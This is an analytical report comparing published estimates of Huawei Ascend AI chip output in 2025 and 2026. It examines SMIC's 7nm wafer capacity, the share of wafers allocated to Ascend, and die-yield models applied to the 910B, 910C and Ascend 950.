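Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 combines other analysts' estimates, so it is not an independent measurement. For the 910C, Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because of the firm's expertise and the "far greater detail" of its work, and because the other estimates were available only through press reports. Those reasons are sensible, but the resulting figure is still close to SemiAnalysis's forecast.

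Epoch AI repeated the 800,000 figure in its 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia. That comparison also starts from a stockpile of 13 million memory stacks, the same number SemiAnalysis had published, and uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts of Chinese memory production for later years. ChinaTalk took its data from Epoch AI, so the 800,000 figures in SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk are largely one estimate.

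The two organisations also disagree about why output stopped near 800,000. Patel and colleagues say Huawei ran short of memory. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei entered 2026 with enough stockpiled memory for another 430,000 910Cs. If so, a lack of memory alone can't have set the 2025 total, although Huawei may have chosen to spread its supply over two years. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* ("The big report on China's AI chips") gives other causes for 2025, probably both foundry capacity and advanced packaging. That suggests Bernstein reached its total by a different method. Its total is therefore stronger evidence than Epoch AI's that SemiAnalysis is roughly right about the number of chips, but it is also evidence against SemiAnalysis's number of 910Cs.

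Mizuho published its estimate four months before SemiAnalysis's forecast, so it can't have copied that forecast, but SemiAnalysis had already published its stockpile figures in April.

The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That full-year total is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's forecast. But 812,000 chips could contain from 812,000 to 1.6 million logic dies, so the IDC total fits Bernstein's even split almost as well as it fits SemiAnalysis's mix.

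Data from DIGITIMES, another market research firm, suggests a lower figure. Its *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that all Chinese vendors together will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than the year before, which implies about 900,000 for 2025. If Huawei shipped 800,000 of those, all other vendors together shipped only 100,000, but Epoch AI calculates from company accounts that Cambricon alone sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip that year. DIGITIMES must therefore have counted fewer Ascends or used a definition of "high-end" that excludes many of them.

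### Objections to the high estimates

Much of the evidence is hard to check. CSIS relies on unnamed officials and industry sources for both the stockpile and the packaging yield. Patel and colleagues attribute their totals to "our data", and SemiAnalysis sells its research by subscription, so most readers can't examine the yields and allocations behind the forecast. Epoch AI publishes its model and inputs, but readers can't check the production count it borrowed in the same way.

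Epoch AI's estimates for other companies give some idea of how wrong such figures can be. It first put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 AI chips at 2.5 million, using evidence from data centres and analysts' assumptions. Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips, where Epoch AI could work from published revenue, its model was about 15% too low. Huawei has published neither chip counts nor revenue for the Ascend. If the 800,000 estimate is too high by the same factor as the Amazon one, the real number is about 450,000.

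Epoch AI gives a much narrower range than that. By computing speed, its 2025 count is equivalent to 530,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's mix of chips equals about 390,000 H100s, which is below that range. Epoch AI's range therefore depends on SemiAnalysis being right about the 910C.

SemiAnalysis can reply that its forecast is at least specific, since it separates the two models and names the sources of the dies and memory. The forecast also fits the foreign parts found in teardowns. Anonymous sources are hard to avoid because Huawei obtained the dies by evading export controls. Patel and colleagues add that their yield assumptions are conservative, but if memory limited production in 2025, better yields would only have left Huawei with more spare dies.

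Patel and colleagues want Washington to keep all HBM out of China and to put CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, on its trade blacklist. Allen wants stronger enforcement of the controls. These positions could bias their estimates, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A high count for 2025 would support the argument that Huawei gained from gaps in the controls, while a low one would support the argument that the controls work. SemiAnalysis's forecast fits both arguments, because output is high while the foreign stockpiles last and falls once they are gone. The policy argument depends most on the claim that memory is the bottleneck, and on that point Epoch AI's model and Bernstein both give a different account of 2025.

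## How many 7nm wafers SMIC makes and how many become Ascend dies

Bernstein partly blames foundry capacity for limiting Ascend output in 2025. SMIC may have had few advanced wafers, or it may have had plenty and used most of them for other chips. Estimates of SMIC's capacity around the end of 2025 differ by a factor of a little over two, while estimates of the share that goes to Ascend differ by a factor of about seven.

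### What limits the number of wafers

A factory builds a chip in layers, repeating the same few steps for each. Deposition tools lay down a thin film, a lithography machine prints a pattern on it with light, etching tools cut the pattern into the film, and inspection tools check for errors. The scarcest type of tool limits how many wafers the line can process in a month.

SMIC needs a lot of tool time per wafer because export controls have kept extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, out of China. SMIC's older deep-ultraviolet machines can't print such fine lines in a single exposure. One workaround is to print coarse lines, coat their sides with a film and remove the original lines, which leaves twice as many lines. Each doubling takes extra deposition and etching.

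In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month at two plants, SN1 and SN2. But its 7nm line, at SN2 in Shanghai, was making only about 20,000. SMIC had stocked up on lithography machines before the Dutch export controls of 2023, but it lacked American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection.

SMIC found the tools it wanted inside China. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei factory in Dongguan had bought them legally, because some US restrictions depended on the buyer and the intended use. SiEn and Pensun had told their American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm, and denied any connection with Huawei. They then had too few customers to use all their equipment. According to CSIS's sources, the parties negotiated a sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed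 it in the first quarter of 2025, and by then all the tools SMIC wanted were at SN2, though some were not yet installed.

Floor space then became the limit. SMIC had earlier indicated that the two plants had room to make 85,000 wafers a month between them, split evenly, which would give SN2 about 42,500. But CSIS's sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. To reach that target, SMIC would have to fit more tools into SN2 than it had planned or start making 7nm chips at SN1 too. CSIS couldn't tell which it intended.

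SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the new tools might not form production lines in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, which quotes the remark, presumes he meant advanced tools.

SMIC can still add capacity legally in some cases. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese firms time to stock up. They add that ASML's older NXT:1980 lithography machine can make 7nm-class chips and that some SMIC plants may still buy it.

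### Capacity figures for 2025 and 2026

The main estimates cover different processes, and some include companies other than SMIC. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei gave a figure for all of China, which TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises. Tom's Hardware quotes an estimate from the bank UBS and says it covers processes as old as 28nm.

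| Estimate | Published | Wafers a month | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | March 2025 | about 20,000 then; target of 50,000 for end-2025 | SMIC, 7nm |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 at end-2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC, 7nm and below |
| Nikkei | February 2026 | under 20,000 then; target of 100,000 in one to two years | all Chinese makers, 7nm and 5nm class |
| UBS | early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 for 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more for 2026 | several Chinese factories, 28nm and below |

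According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. Doubling would bring capacity to 40,000 wafers a month from a base of 20,000, or to 90,000 from SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000.

Nikkei's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. It is less than half of SemiAnalysis's for almost the same date, even though it covers more companies. Nikkei was describing output and SemiAnalysis capacity, but SMIC seems to leave few finished lines idle. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. If SemiAnalysis counted the tools that Zhao described, which SMIC owns but can't yet combine into working lines, that would explain more of the gap. Nikkei's sources may also have been repeating an old number. Their figure is no higher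 than the one CSIS gave a year earlier, so if both are right, the equipment from SiEn and Pensun had added nothing.

The UBS figures probably don't show that SMIC's 7nm capacity is small. Tom's Hardware treats the UBS note as support for a low number, reasoning that if China has only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 28nm and below, SMIC's 7nm lines must make far fewer. But the sentence it quotes from UBS is about "combined capacity expansion", which may mean capacity added each year. UBS also mentions a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. If 50,000 to 60,000 were the total, China would have to nearly triple its capacity in a year to reach that target, whereas yearly additions of that size would bring it close.

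None of these estimates separates SMIC's main 7nm-class process, N+2, from its successor, N+3. SMIC makes the Ascend 950's logic dies on N+3, according to Epoch AI. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and found that its finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, about 19% closer than on N+2. At that spacing, SMIC has to double the printed lines twice instead of once, which adds steps and cost. The same tools should therefore process fewer wafers on N+3 than on N+2, so SMIC's wafer capacity could grow more slowly than its stock of equipment as production shifts to the Ascend 950.

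In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights judged that N+3 was not viable for data-centre AI chips because yields would be too low. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing one version of the Ascend 950 by then, though low yields may make the chip expensive.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has also started making 7nm-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. The AI chip designer Biren is reportedly exploring the new line (domain-b's *China's No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance*), so Hua Hong's wafers won't necessarily go to Huawei.

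### How outsiders estimate capacity

SMIC's accounts help only a little in estimating its 7nm output. The 93.7% figure is an average over all its factories, most of which make older kinds of chips. Zhao told analysts that SMIC would add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month during 2026, but Tom's Hardware expects much of that to be for older processes.

Patel and colleagues point out that many key Japanese equipment suppliers now get well over 40% of their revenue from China. Toolmakers' sales show how much equipment reaches China, but not where it ends up. An analyst who followed SiEn's and Pensun's purchases would have assigned the equipment to older chips and missed the tools' later move to SMIC's 7nm line.

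Satellite images can show a new building and give an upper limit on its floor space. Taylor Ogan, a technology investor in Shenzhen quoted by CSIS, says anyone can see on Google Earth where Huawei has built a lithography laboratory on empty land. But the images can't show which tools are inside or whether they are running. Teardowns can show which process was used to make a chip, but not how many wafers SMIC made with it.

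That leaves anonymous sources, who supplied both CSIS's figure of 20,000 and Nikkei's figure. Outsiders can't check how much of SemiAnalysis's 45,000 comes from installed tools and how much from tools not yet installed.

### The ceiling if every wafer went to Ascend

At 20,000 wafers a month and CSIS's figure of 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC could make 3.84 million good Ascend dies a year if it used every wafer for them. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for 1.92 million chips, of which about 1.4 million would work if a quarter failed after assembly.

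Huawei couldn't have built that many in 2025, because 1.92 million pairs would need more than 15 million memory stacks and SemiAnalysis thinks China had obtained 13 million in all. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 chips for 2025 would take only about half of the 20,000 wafers, even if SMIC made every die. So even at the lowest capacity estimate, foundry capacity could have limited Huawei's output in 2025 only if SMIC used a large share of its wafers for other products.

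### Who else uses the wafers

Huawei's phones, which use more than 50 million processors a year by McGuire's count, are probably the largest competing use of SMIC's 7nm wafers. About 460 dies the size of the Kirin 9020, a recent Huawei phone processor of 137 mm², fit on a wafer, and CSIS puts SMIC's yield on such chips at 50% to 70%. At those yields, making 50 million phone chips a year takes 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month. The number is lower if many of Huawei's cheaper phones use smaller or older chips, but phones alone could still use most of the output of a line that makes 20,000 wafers a month.

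SMIC also has a commercial reason to favour phone processors. At a 60% yield, one wafer gives about 275 of them, while a wafer of Ascend dies gives enough for six working 910Cs. Patel and colleagues say this is why SMIC has given Ascend a fairly small share of its wafers so far.

They expect that to change, because strategically Huawei has "zero reason" to make so many phone chips. Xiaomi and Oppo can have theirs made at TSMC, so SMIC doesn't have to make phone chips for the whole country. That is a reason for the Chinese government to accept fewer Huawei phones, but it is less persuasive for Huawei, which can't openly use TSMC and would lose phone sales to those competitors.

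Server processors and network equipment also need advanced wafers. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make its latest server processor, on a 5nm process, and its network switches. If so, this has left more of SMIC's wafers for Ascend. If Taiwan and the United States close that route, Huawei will have to move some of those chips to SMIC, and Ascend's share of SMIC's wafers could fall even as SMIC grows.

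Other AI chip designers also compete for SMIC's 7nm wafers. Cambricon, the best known, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see the shortage of these wafers as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei has more influence over SMIC than any other customer and can limit its competitors' supply. But the Financial Times expected SMIC's expansion to give Cambricon, MetaX and Biren larger shares. Both can be true if Huawei gets more wafers but a smaller share of SMIC's total.

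### Estimates of Ascend's share

SemiAnalysis says a single-digit share of SMIC's advanced wafers is enough for a million Ascend dies. If it means a million a year, the claim holds for 2026 on its own capacity figure of 60,000 wafers a month. At 16 good dies per wafer, 9% of those wafers would give just over a million dies a year. At Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month, the same share would give about 350,000.

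Some of SemiAnalysis's other estimates would require a much larger share of SMIC's advanced capacity than 9%. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could make 1.2 million dies in the last quarter of 2025. At 16 good dies per wafer, that would take 25,000 wafers a month, more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity. With 9% of 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make only 970,000 dies a quarter, even if every die worked. Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month would yield "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies. 3DTested reports the same claim as several million a year, which is possible.

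3DTested also attributes to SemiAnalysis a scenario in which SMIC uses half its wafers for Ascend and makes over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026, at a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month comes to 7.2 million dies in a quarter, and at that yield fewer than 3.6 million of them would work. Either the scenario assumes more wafers than SemiAnalysis has published, or one of the numbers is wrong.

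Erich Grunewald (The Substrate, 2026) assumes that Huawei takes 75% of the advanced wafers and uses half of those for AI chips, or 37.5% of all advanced wafers. McGuire's two cases used 25% and 50%. The table shows how many dies each share gives in a full year, at 16 good dies per wafer.

| Share of wafers for Ascend | 20,000 wafers a month | 45,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (top of SemiAnalysis's single digits) | 0.35 million | 0.78 million | 1.0 million |
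| 25% (McGuire, low case) | 0.96 million | 2.2 million | 2.9 million |
| 37.5% (Grunewald) | 1.4 million | 3.2 million | 4.3 million |
| 50% (McGuire, high case) | 1.9 million | 4.3 million | 5.8 million |
| 100% | 3.8 million | 8.6 million | 11.5 million |

According to 3DTested, JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to make 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. For Cambricon, it expected 25,000 to 30,000 large chips in 2025, 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027. In this forecast, Cambricon gains more than Huawei between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that JP Morgan doesn't expect Huawei to keep its competitors out.

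JP Morgan counts "700 mm²-equivalent" dies, which is a measure of silicon area, and assigns them to years by when the wafers enter the factory. 3DTested says the totals should be close to the number of finished processors, which is true only for the single-die 910B. If all of Huawei's dies for 2025 went into 910Cs, they would make about 225,000 to 245,000 working chips. That is only a little above the Commerce Department's limit of 200,000, which supports the reading that Commerce counted only chips with Chinese-made dies. In 2026 the same area yields more dies, because the Ascend 950's dies are only about 400 mm² each. The area of 800,000 dies of 700 mm² is enough for 700,000 Ascend 950s before packaging losses.

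At 16 good dies per wafer, JP Morgan's die count for 2025 requires 3,100 to 3,400 wafers a month, about 7% of SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000 or 16% of Nikkei's 20,000. Adding the 13,000 to 18,000 wafers for phones gives roughly 20,000, so JP Morgan's count is consistent with Nikkei's capacity figure. Grunewald's split is not, because it would leave Huawei only 7,500 wafers a month for everything except AI chips, about half of what its phones seem to need. With SemiAnalysis's figure, the same split would leave nearly 17,000, which is about enough.

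The evidence supports two consistent accounts of SMIC. Either it makes about 20,000 advanced wafers a month, most of which become phone chips, and well under a million Ascend dies a year, or it makes more than twice as many wafers and can produce several million Ascend dies a year. An estimate that combines the capacity from one account with the allocation from the other may not leave enough wafers for Huawei's phones.

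### Huawei's own factories

All of these figures would be too low if Huawei had a large chip factory of its own. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year, and two more in 2026. TrendForce reports that the three plants together could, at full production, make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Huawei told the Financial Times it had no plans to own factories, and the plants' ownership is unclear, according to Particle News' *China targets tripling AI chip output in 2026 to curb Nvidia reliance*.

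Patel and colleagues believe Huawei does own and run them. They estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More recent reports describe a network of at least 11 factories, some of them for memory, behind state-owned fronts, but Huawei denies that the network exists (*Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026)).

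The spending is good evidence that Huawei is trying to make its own chips, but much weaker evidence that it makes many. Patel and colleagues themselves wrote in September 2025 that SMIC still did all of Huawei's high-volume production. 3DTested doubted that a Huawei factory could yet make data-centre chips. In early 2026 Tom's Hardware called SMIC the only Chinese company able to make 7nm-class chips, and said the Huawei-linked firms PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao were building pilot lines.

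Adding a separate amount for Huawei's factories, based on the tools Huawei has bought, could also count some of those tools twice. If CSIS's sources are right, equipment from Huawei's Dongguan factory went to SMIC in early 2025 and is already part of SMIC's capacity.

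## Die size and yield: how many good dies come from a wafer

CSIS's figure of 16 good Ascend dies per wafer assumes about 80 dies on each wafer and a 20% yield. The number of dies follows from the die and wafer sizes, but the yield is disputed. Reports range from 20% to 50%, so a wafer could produce 16 to 40 good dies.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

The 910B's logic die measures 21.32 mm by 31.22 mm, or 665.61 mm². Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* bases this size on photographs that Kurnalsalts published of the chip with its packaging removed. CSIS uses the same area to the second decimal place, so both probably rely on one measurement.

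A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², 106 times that of the die. Fewer than 106 dies fit, because rectangles at the edge of a round wafer come out incomplete. A standard approximation subtracts them:

> **dies per wafer** = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die of area A, which roughly counts the dies lost at the edge. For the 910B this gives 106 − 26 = 80 dies per wafer.

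The formula leaves out the unusable rim of the wafer and the narrow strips between dies where the saw cuts. CSET allowed 3 mm for the rim and 0.1 mm for the strips when it calculated that 120 dies of the 2019 Ascend fit on a wafer. The 910B's dies are larger, and with the same allowances between 76 and 85 fit, depending on how the grid of dies lines up with the wafer's centre.

SMIC's version of the die could also be larger than the one in the photographs. Tom's Hardware says only that SMIC allegedly made the photographed die, and TSMC made dies for the 910B too. The 910B's die is 46% larger than the 2019 die even though it has fewer cores. Tom's Hardware thinks the most likely reason is that SMIC packs transistors less densely than TSMC, in which case the same design would be larger when SMIC makes it. But CSET found that Huawei had also increased the main on-chip memory from 32 MB to 192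 MB, which would enlarge the die at either foundry.

JP Morgan counts Huawei's output in dies of 700 mm², a round figure. About 76 dies of that size would fit on a wafer, and each would be more likely to contain a flaw than a die of 665.61 mm². If SMIC gets a 20% yield at 665.61 mm², it would get about 18% at 700 mm², or 14 good dies per wafer instead of 16. The uncertainty about die size therefore changes the count by about an eighth, far less than the uncertainty about yield does.

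### From flaws to yield

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal flaws land on the wafer at random, each independently of the others. If there are D flaws per square centimetre on average, a die of area A has A × D of them on average. The chance that a particular die has none is then:

> **die yield** = e^(−A × D)

The 910B's die covers 6.66 cm². Under the Poisson yield model, a 20% yield implies 0.24 defects per cm², or an average of 1.6 per die, and a 40% yield implies 0.14 per cm². SMIC would therefore have to cut defects per cm² by about 43% to raise this die's yield from 20% to 40%.

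Yield falls exponentially with die area. According to CSIS, when Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, about 41.5% of the dies were free of defects, while Apple's A12 phone processor had a yield above 90% at roughly the same defect rate. Nvidia's A100, launched that year, has a die of 826 mm², and the A12's is about 83 mm². A yield of 41.5% on the A100 implies 0.11 defects per cm², and at that rate the model predicts a yield of 92% for the A12.

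At that defect density, TSMC would have yielded about 49% on a die the size of the 910B's. SMIC's reported 20% implies 2.3 times as many defects per square centimetre, which is poor but not absurd for a foundry that has no EUV machines and is short of inspection tools.

Real flaws tend to cluster. A scratch or a badly adjusted tool can ruin several neighbouring dies, and the edge of a wafer is often worse than the middle. When many flaws fall on the same few dies, more of the others escape, so the yield is higher than the Poisson model predicts for the same number of flaws. Engineers often use a negative binomial model instead:

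> **die yield** = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A low α means that flaws cluster strongly, while a very high α gives nearly the same yield as the Poisson model. With α at 2, an average of 1.6 flaws per die gives a yield of 31%, compared with 20% under Poisson. SMIC could work out α from its own test results, but outsiders don't have them, so they can use the model only to see how much clustering might affect yield.

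Both formulas also leave out the yield lost when a data-centre die has no particular flaw but runs too slowly or uses too much power. Ahmad and Wagner found that some processor cores in Huawei's newest phone chip, made on SMIC's N+3 process, could not hold their rated top speeds, though heat may be the cause.

### The conflicting reports

The table lists the main public yield figures. The last two columns come from the Poisson model and assume that each figure is a die yield, which is questionable for some of them.

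| Source | Date | Reported yield | Product | Implied flaws per cm² | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | November 2024 | 20% | 910C | 0.24 | 16 |
| Reuters | November 2024 | 50% | 910B | 0.10 | 40 |
| Financial Times | February 2025 | about 40% | 910C | 0.14 | 32 |
| CSIS | March 2025 | 20% | 910B die | 0.24 | 16 |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | about 30% | not specified | 0.18 | 24 |

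Reuters reported its 20% yield figure for the 910C on 21 November 2024. TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) put the figure in its headline. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) gave it alongside the 50% figure for the 910B and called a 20% yield unsustainable in the long run.

Three months later the Financial Times reported that the yield had risen to nearly 40%. According to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, this made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%, which it regarded as the industry standard. At TSMC's 2020 defect density, the yield for a die this size would be below 60%.

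Zuhair's *Huawei's Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA's H100* presented the 910C's 40% yield as a match for Nvidia's. But the H100's die is larger, at 814 mm², so even if its yield is also 40%, TSMC, which makes it, has about 18% fewer flaws per square centimetre.

CSIS's industry sources said the Financial Times was wrong and the yield was still 20%. Mizuho's analyst later estimated SMIC's yields at about 30%, between the two figures. The analyst called them "fairly low" in a note that Saleem quotes in *Mizuho*, but didn't say which chip the estimate covers.

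The Reuters and Financial Times figures probably measure different things. If both were die yields, SMIC would have doubled its yield from 20% between late November and late February. Tsai and Li date the 20% figure to September 2024, which would allow a little more time, but the Reuters report came out in November. Foundries improve quickly when a process is new, but SMIC had been making 7nm chips since 2021, and the extra inspection tools it bought from other Chinese firms were only arriving in early 2025.

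### What a 910C yield measures

The 910B and the 910C use the same die, so Reuters's two figures can't both be the share of working dies on a wafer. A 910C yield figure may also include packaging losses.

The figures would be consistent if someone had multiplied the chance that both dies work by the share of packages that survive assembly. If half of all dies work, two picked at random will both work 25% of the time, and an 80% assembly yield reduces that to 20%. Manufacturers test dies first and package only the good ones, but a source could still have calculated the yield of a two-die chip this way.

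Huawei may also set a higher standard for dies used in the 910C. Saleem gives the 910C's speed as 800 trillion operations a second, twice the 400 trillion that CSET lists for the fastest 910B. A die good enough only for a cheaper 910B would therefore not be good enough for a full-speed 910C.

Packaging losses don't easily explain why the Financial Times's 40% is higher than CSIS's 20%. CSIS's figure excludes packaging, because its sources gave the 75% survival rate separately. If the 40% already includes the loss of a quarter of packages, the die yield behind it is 53%, which is even further from 20%. In that case, multiplying the 40% by 75% again in the output formula would make the estimate a quarter too low.

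### A test against phone chips

The 910B's yield can be roughly checked against SMIC's yield on phone processors, which CSIS puts at 50% to 70%. A 910B die is 4.86 times as large as the 137 mm² Kirin 9020. In the Poisson model, the 910B's yield therefore equals the Kirin's yield raised to the power of 4.86. Epoch AI uses the same method to calculate that a 70% yield on the Kirin would mean only 12% on an 800 mm² die.

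| Yield on a 137 mm² phone die | Flaws per cm² (Poisson) | Ascend yield, random flaws | Ascend yield, clustered flaws (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 3% | 11% |
| 60% | 0.37 | 8% | 17% |
| 70% | 0.26 | 18% | 26% |

CSIS's 20% yield for Ascend dies is therefore consistent with its phone-die figure only if the phone yield is near the top of its range or flaws cluster. The Financial Times's 40% would require a phone-die yield of about 83% if flaws are random (the Poisson model), or 80% if they cluster. A 50% Ascend yield would require 87% on phone dies with random flaws.

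The test favours 20%, but less strongly than it appears to, because both the phone range and the 20% come from CSIS. If its sources were too pessimistic about SMIC in general, both would be too low. CSIS also doesn't say which phone chip it means or whether the range includes phone chips with some parts switched off. A yield figure for phone chips from another source would make the test much better.

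### Dies that partly work

If an AI processor has a faulty core, the maker can switch that core off and sell the chip as a slower model. Nvidia designs its chips with spare parts for this purpose, and CSIS explains that Nvidia can disable a damaged part by blowing tiny fuses on the finished silicon. The A100's die has 128 of Nvidia's basic processing blocks, but Nvidia sells it with 108 switched on.

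Huawei does something similar with the 910B, whose models have 20 to 25 active cores. The photographs show 25 cores on the die, not the 32 CSET had thought possible, so Huawei turns off at most five in the models it lists.

CSIS thinks the gap between its 20% yield figure and the Financial Times's 40% could come from counting different dies. CSIS counts only dies with no flaws, or none that affect performance. The Financial Times's sources may have also counted dies that work at reduced performance.

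To check whether this is possible using the Poisson model, suppose a flaw in a core disables only that core, but a flaw anywhere else makes the whole die unusable. At these defect densities, hardly any dies have more than five bad cores, so the saleable share depends almost entirely on how much of the die lies outside the cores. CSET's measurements imply that the cores cover 40% of the die in the 2019 chip. If they cover the same share of the 910B and 20% of its dies are flawless, 38% are saleable.

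That is very close to the Financial Times's figure, but it depends on the assumed core area. If the cores are no larger than in 2019, they cover only 21% of the 910B's bigger die, and the saleable share is 28%, close to Mizuho's estimate. The cores are probably larger now, because Huawei has added a second vector unit to each. Huawei may also be able to repair some flaws in the large on-chip memory, as chipmakers often do with spare rows, which would raise the share further.

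CSET believes that Huawei lowered its top 910B from 25 active cores to 24, which would leave one spare. With cores covering 40% of the die, accepting one bad core raises the share of dies that qualify from 20% to 33%. CSIS's 20% figure may already include such dies, because a die with 24 working cores performs well enough for the top model.

The two measures are easily confused, as with a South Korean report that four out of five 910B chips were defective. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found that some automatic translators took this to mean the chips were unusable, and others that they merely had defects. Tom's Hardware doubted that only 20% were usable, because making them would then be financially unreasonable. That argument is weaker for Huawei than for most companies, since Huawei can't openly buy better dies abroad and has government backing. Still, the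 report would be easier to believe if 20% of the chips were flawless and a larger share could be sold.

The saleable share is the right yield for counting finished chips, provided that Huawei sells the weaker dies. CSIS says customers show little interest in them, but Huawei lists 910B models with 20 cores, so it must expect to sell some. The shift to the 910C in 2025 probably made weaker dies less valuable, because a full-speed 910C needs two strong dies. For early 2025, 16 good dies per wafer is a reasonable figure for the 910C. For the 910B it could be 22 to 30, even if CSIS's 20% is correct.

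### Yields after early 2025

CSIS expected SMIC's yield to rise well above 20% over time. SMIC was adding inspection and measurement tools, which help engineers find the causes of flaws, and higher production gives them more wafers to learn from. CSIS didn't expect SMIC to match TSMC's best 7nm yields on AI chips, which TSMC reached with EUV machines.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues still called SMIC's yields poor, particularly on large dies, but thought SMIC was very likely to beat the yields in their forecast. They stressed that small gains matter. Each percentage point adds 0.8 good dies per wafer, so going from 20% to 21% raises output per wafer by 5%, while going from 40% to 41% raises it by only 2.5%.

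The clearest later figure is for Cambricon, a competitor of Huawei. In an article on Cambricon's plans for 2026, Tom's Hardware put the yield of the company's AI chips at SMIC at about 20%, with the rest missing their targets for defects, speed or voltage. It added that Cambricon might be able to sell some of the failures as lesser products, so the figure has the same ambiguity as those for Ascend. Cambricon's engineers have also had fewer wafers to learn from than Huawei's. Still, the figure suggests that SMIC had not solved its problem with large dies by the end of 2025.

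No comparable report gives a 2026 yield for the 910B's die. An estimate that uses a yield of 40% or more for that year assumes improvement, and the Cambricon figure is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

### What the Ascend 950's smaller dies imply

The Ascend 950 has two logic dies, like the 910C, but each is only about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield. McGuire took the chip's lower performance as a possible sign that Huawei had to design the chip around what SMIC could make.

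About 143 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer. At 0.24 defects per cm², where the 910B's die has a 20% yield, the smaller die has a 38% yield. A wafer then gives 54 good dies, enough for 27 Ascend 950s, compared with eight 910Cs. The next table repeats the calculation for other defect densities. Its last column adjusts for the 950's lower speed, which is about 62% of a 910C's computing power under Epoch AI's method of expressing chips as fractions of an Nvidia H100.

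| Flaws per cm² | 910C: die yield | 910Cs per wafer | 950: die yield | 950s per wafer | Computing power per wafer, 950 against 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 20% | 8 | 38% | 27 | 2.1 times |
| 0.14 | 40% | 16 | 58% | 41 | 1.6 times |
| 0.10 | 50% | 20 | 66% | 47 | 1.5 times |
| none | 100% | 40 | 100% | 71 | 1.1 times |

*Counts are before packaging losses and assume the same defect density for both dies.*

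If SMIC made flawless wafers, switching to the 950 would give Huawei only about a tenth more computing power per wafer, and each chip would be weaker. If the old die's yield were 20%, the switch would double computing power per wafer. The smaller die therefore helps most when a foundry's yields are low, and to that extent Epoch AI and McGuire are describing the same problem. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also says that smaller dies combined with advanced packaging would let Chinese firms reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

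Huawei may also have shrunk the die for other reasons. For example, the version of the 950 with slower memory could not have supplied data fast enough for a much larger die.

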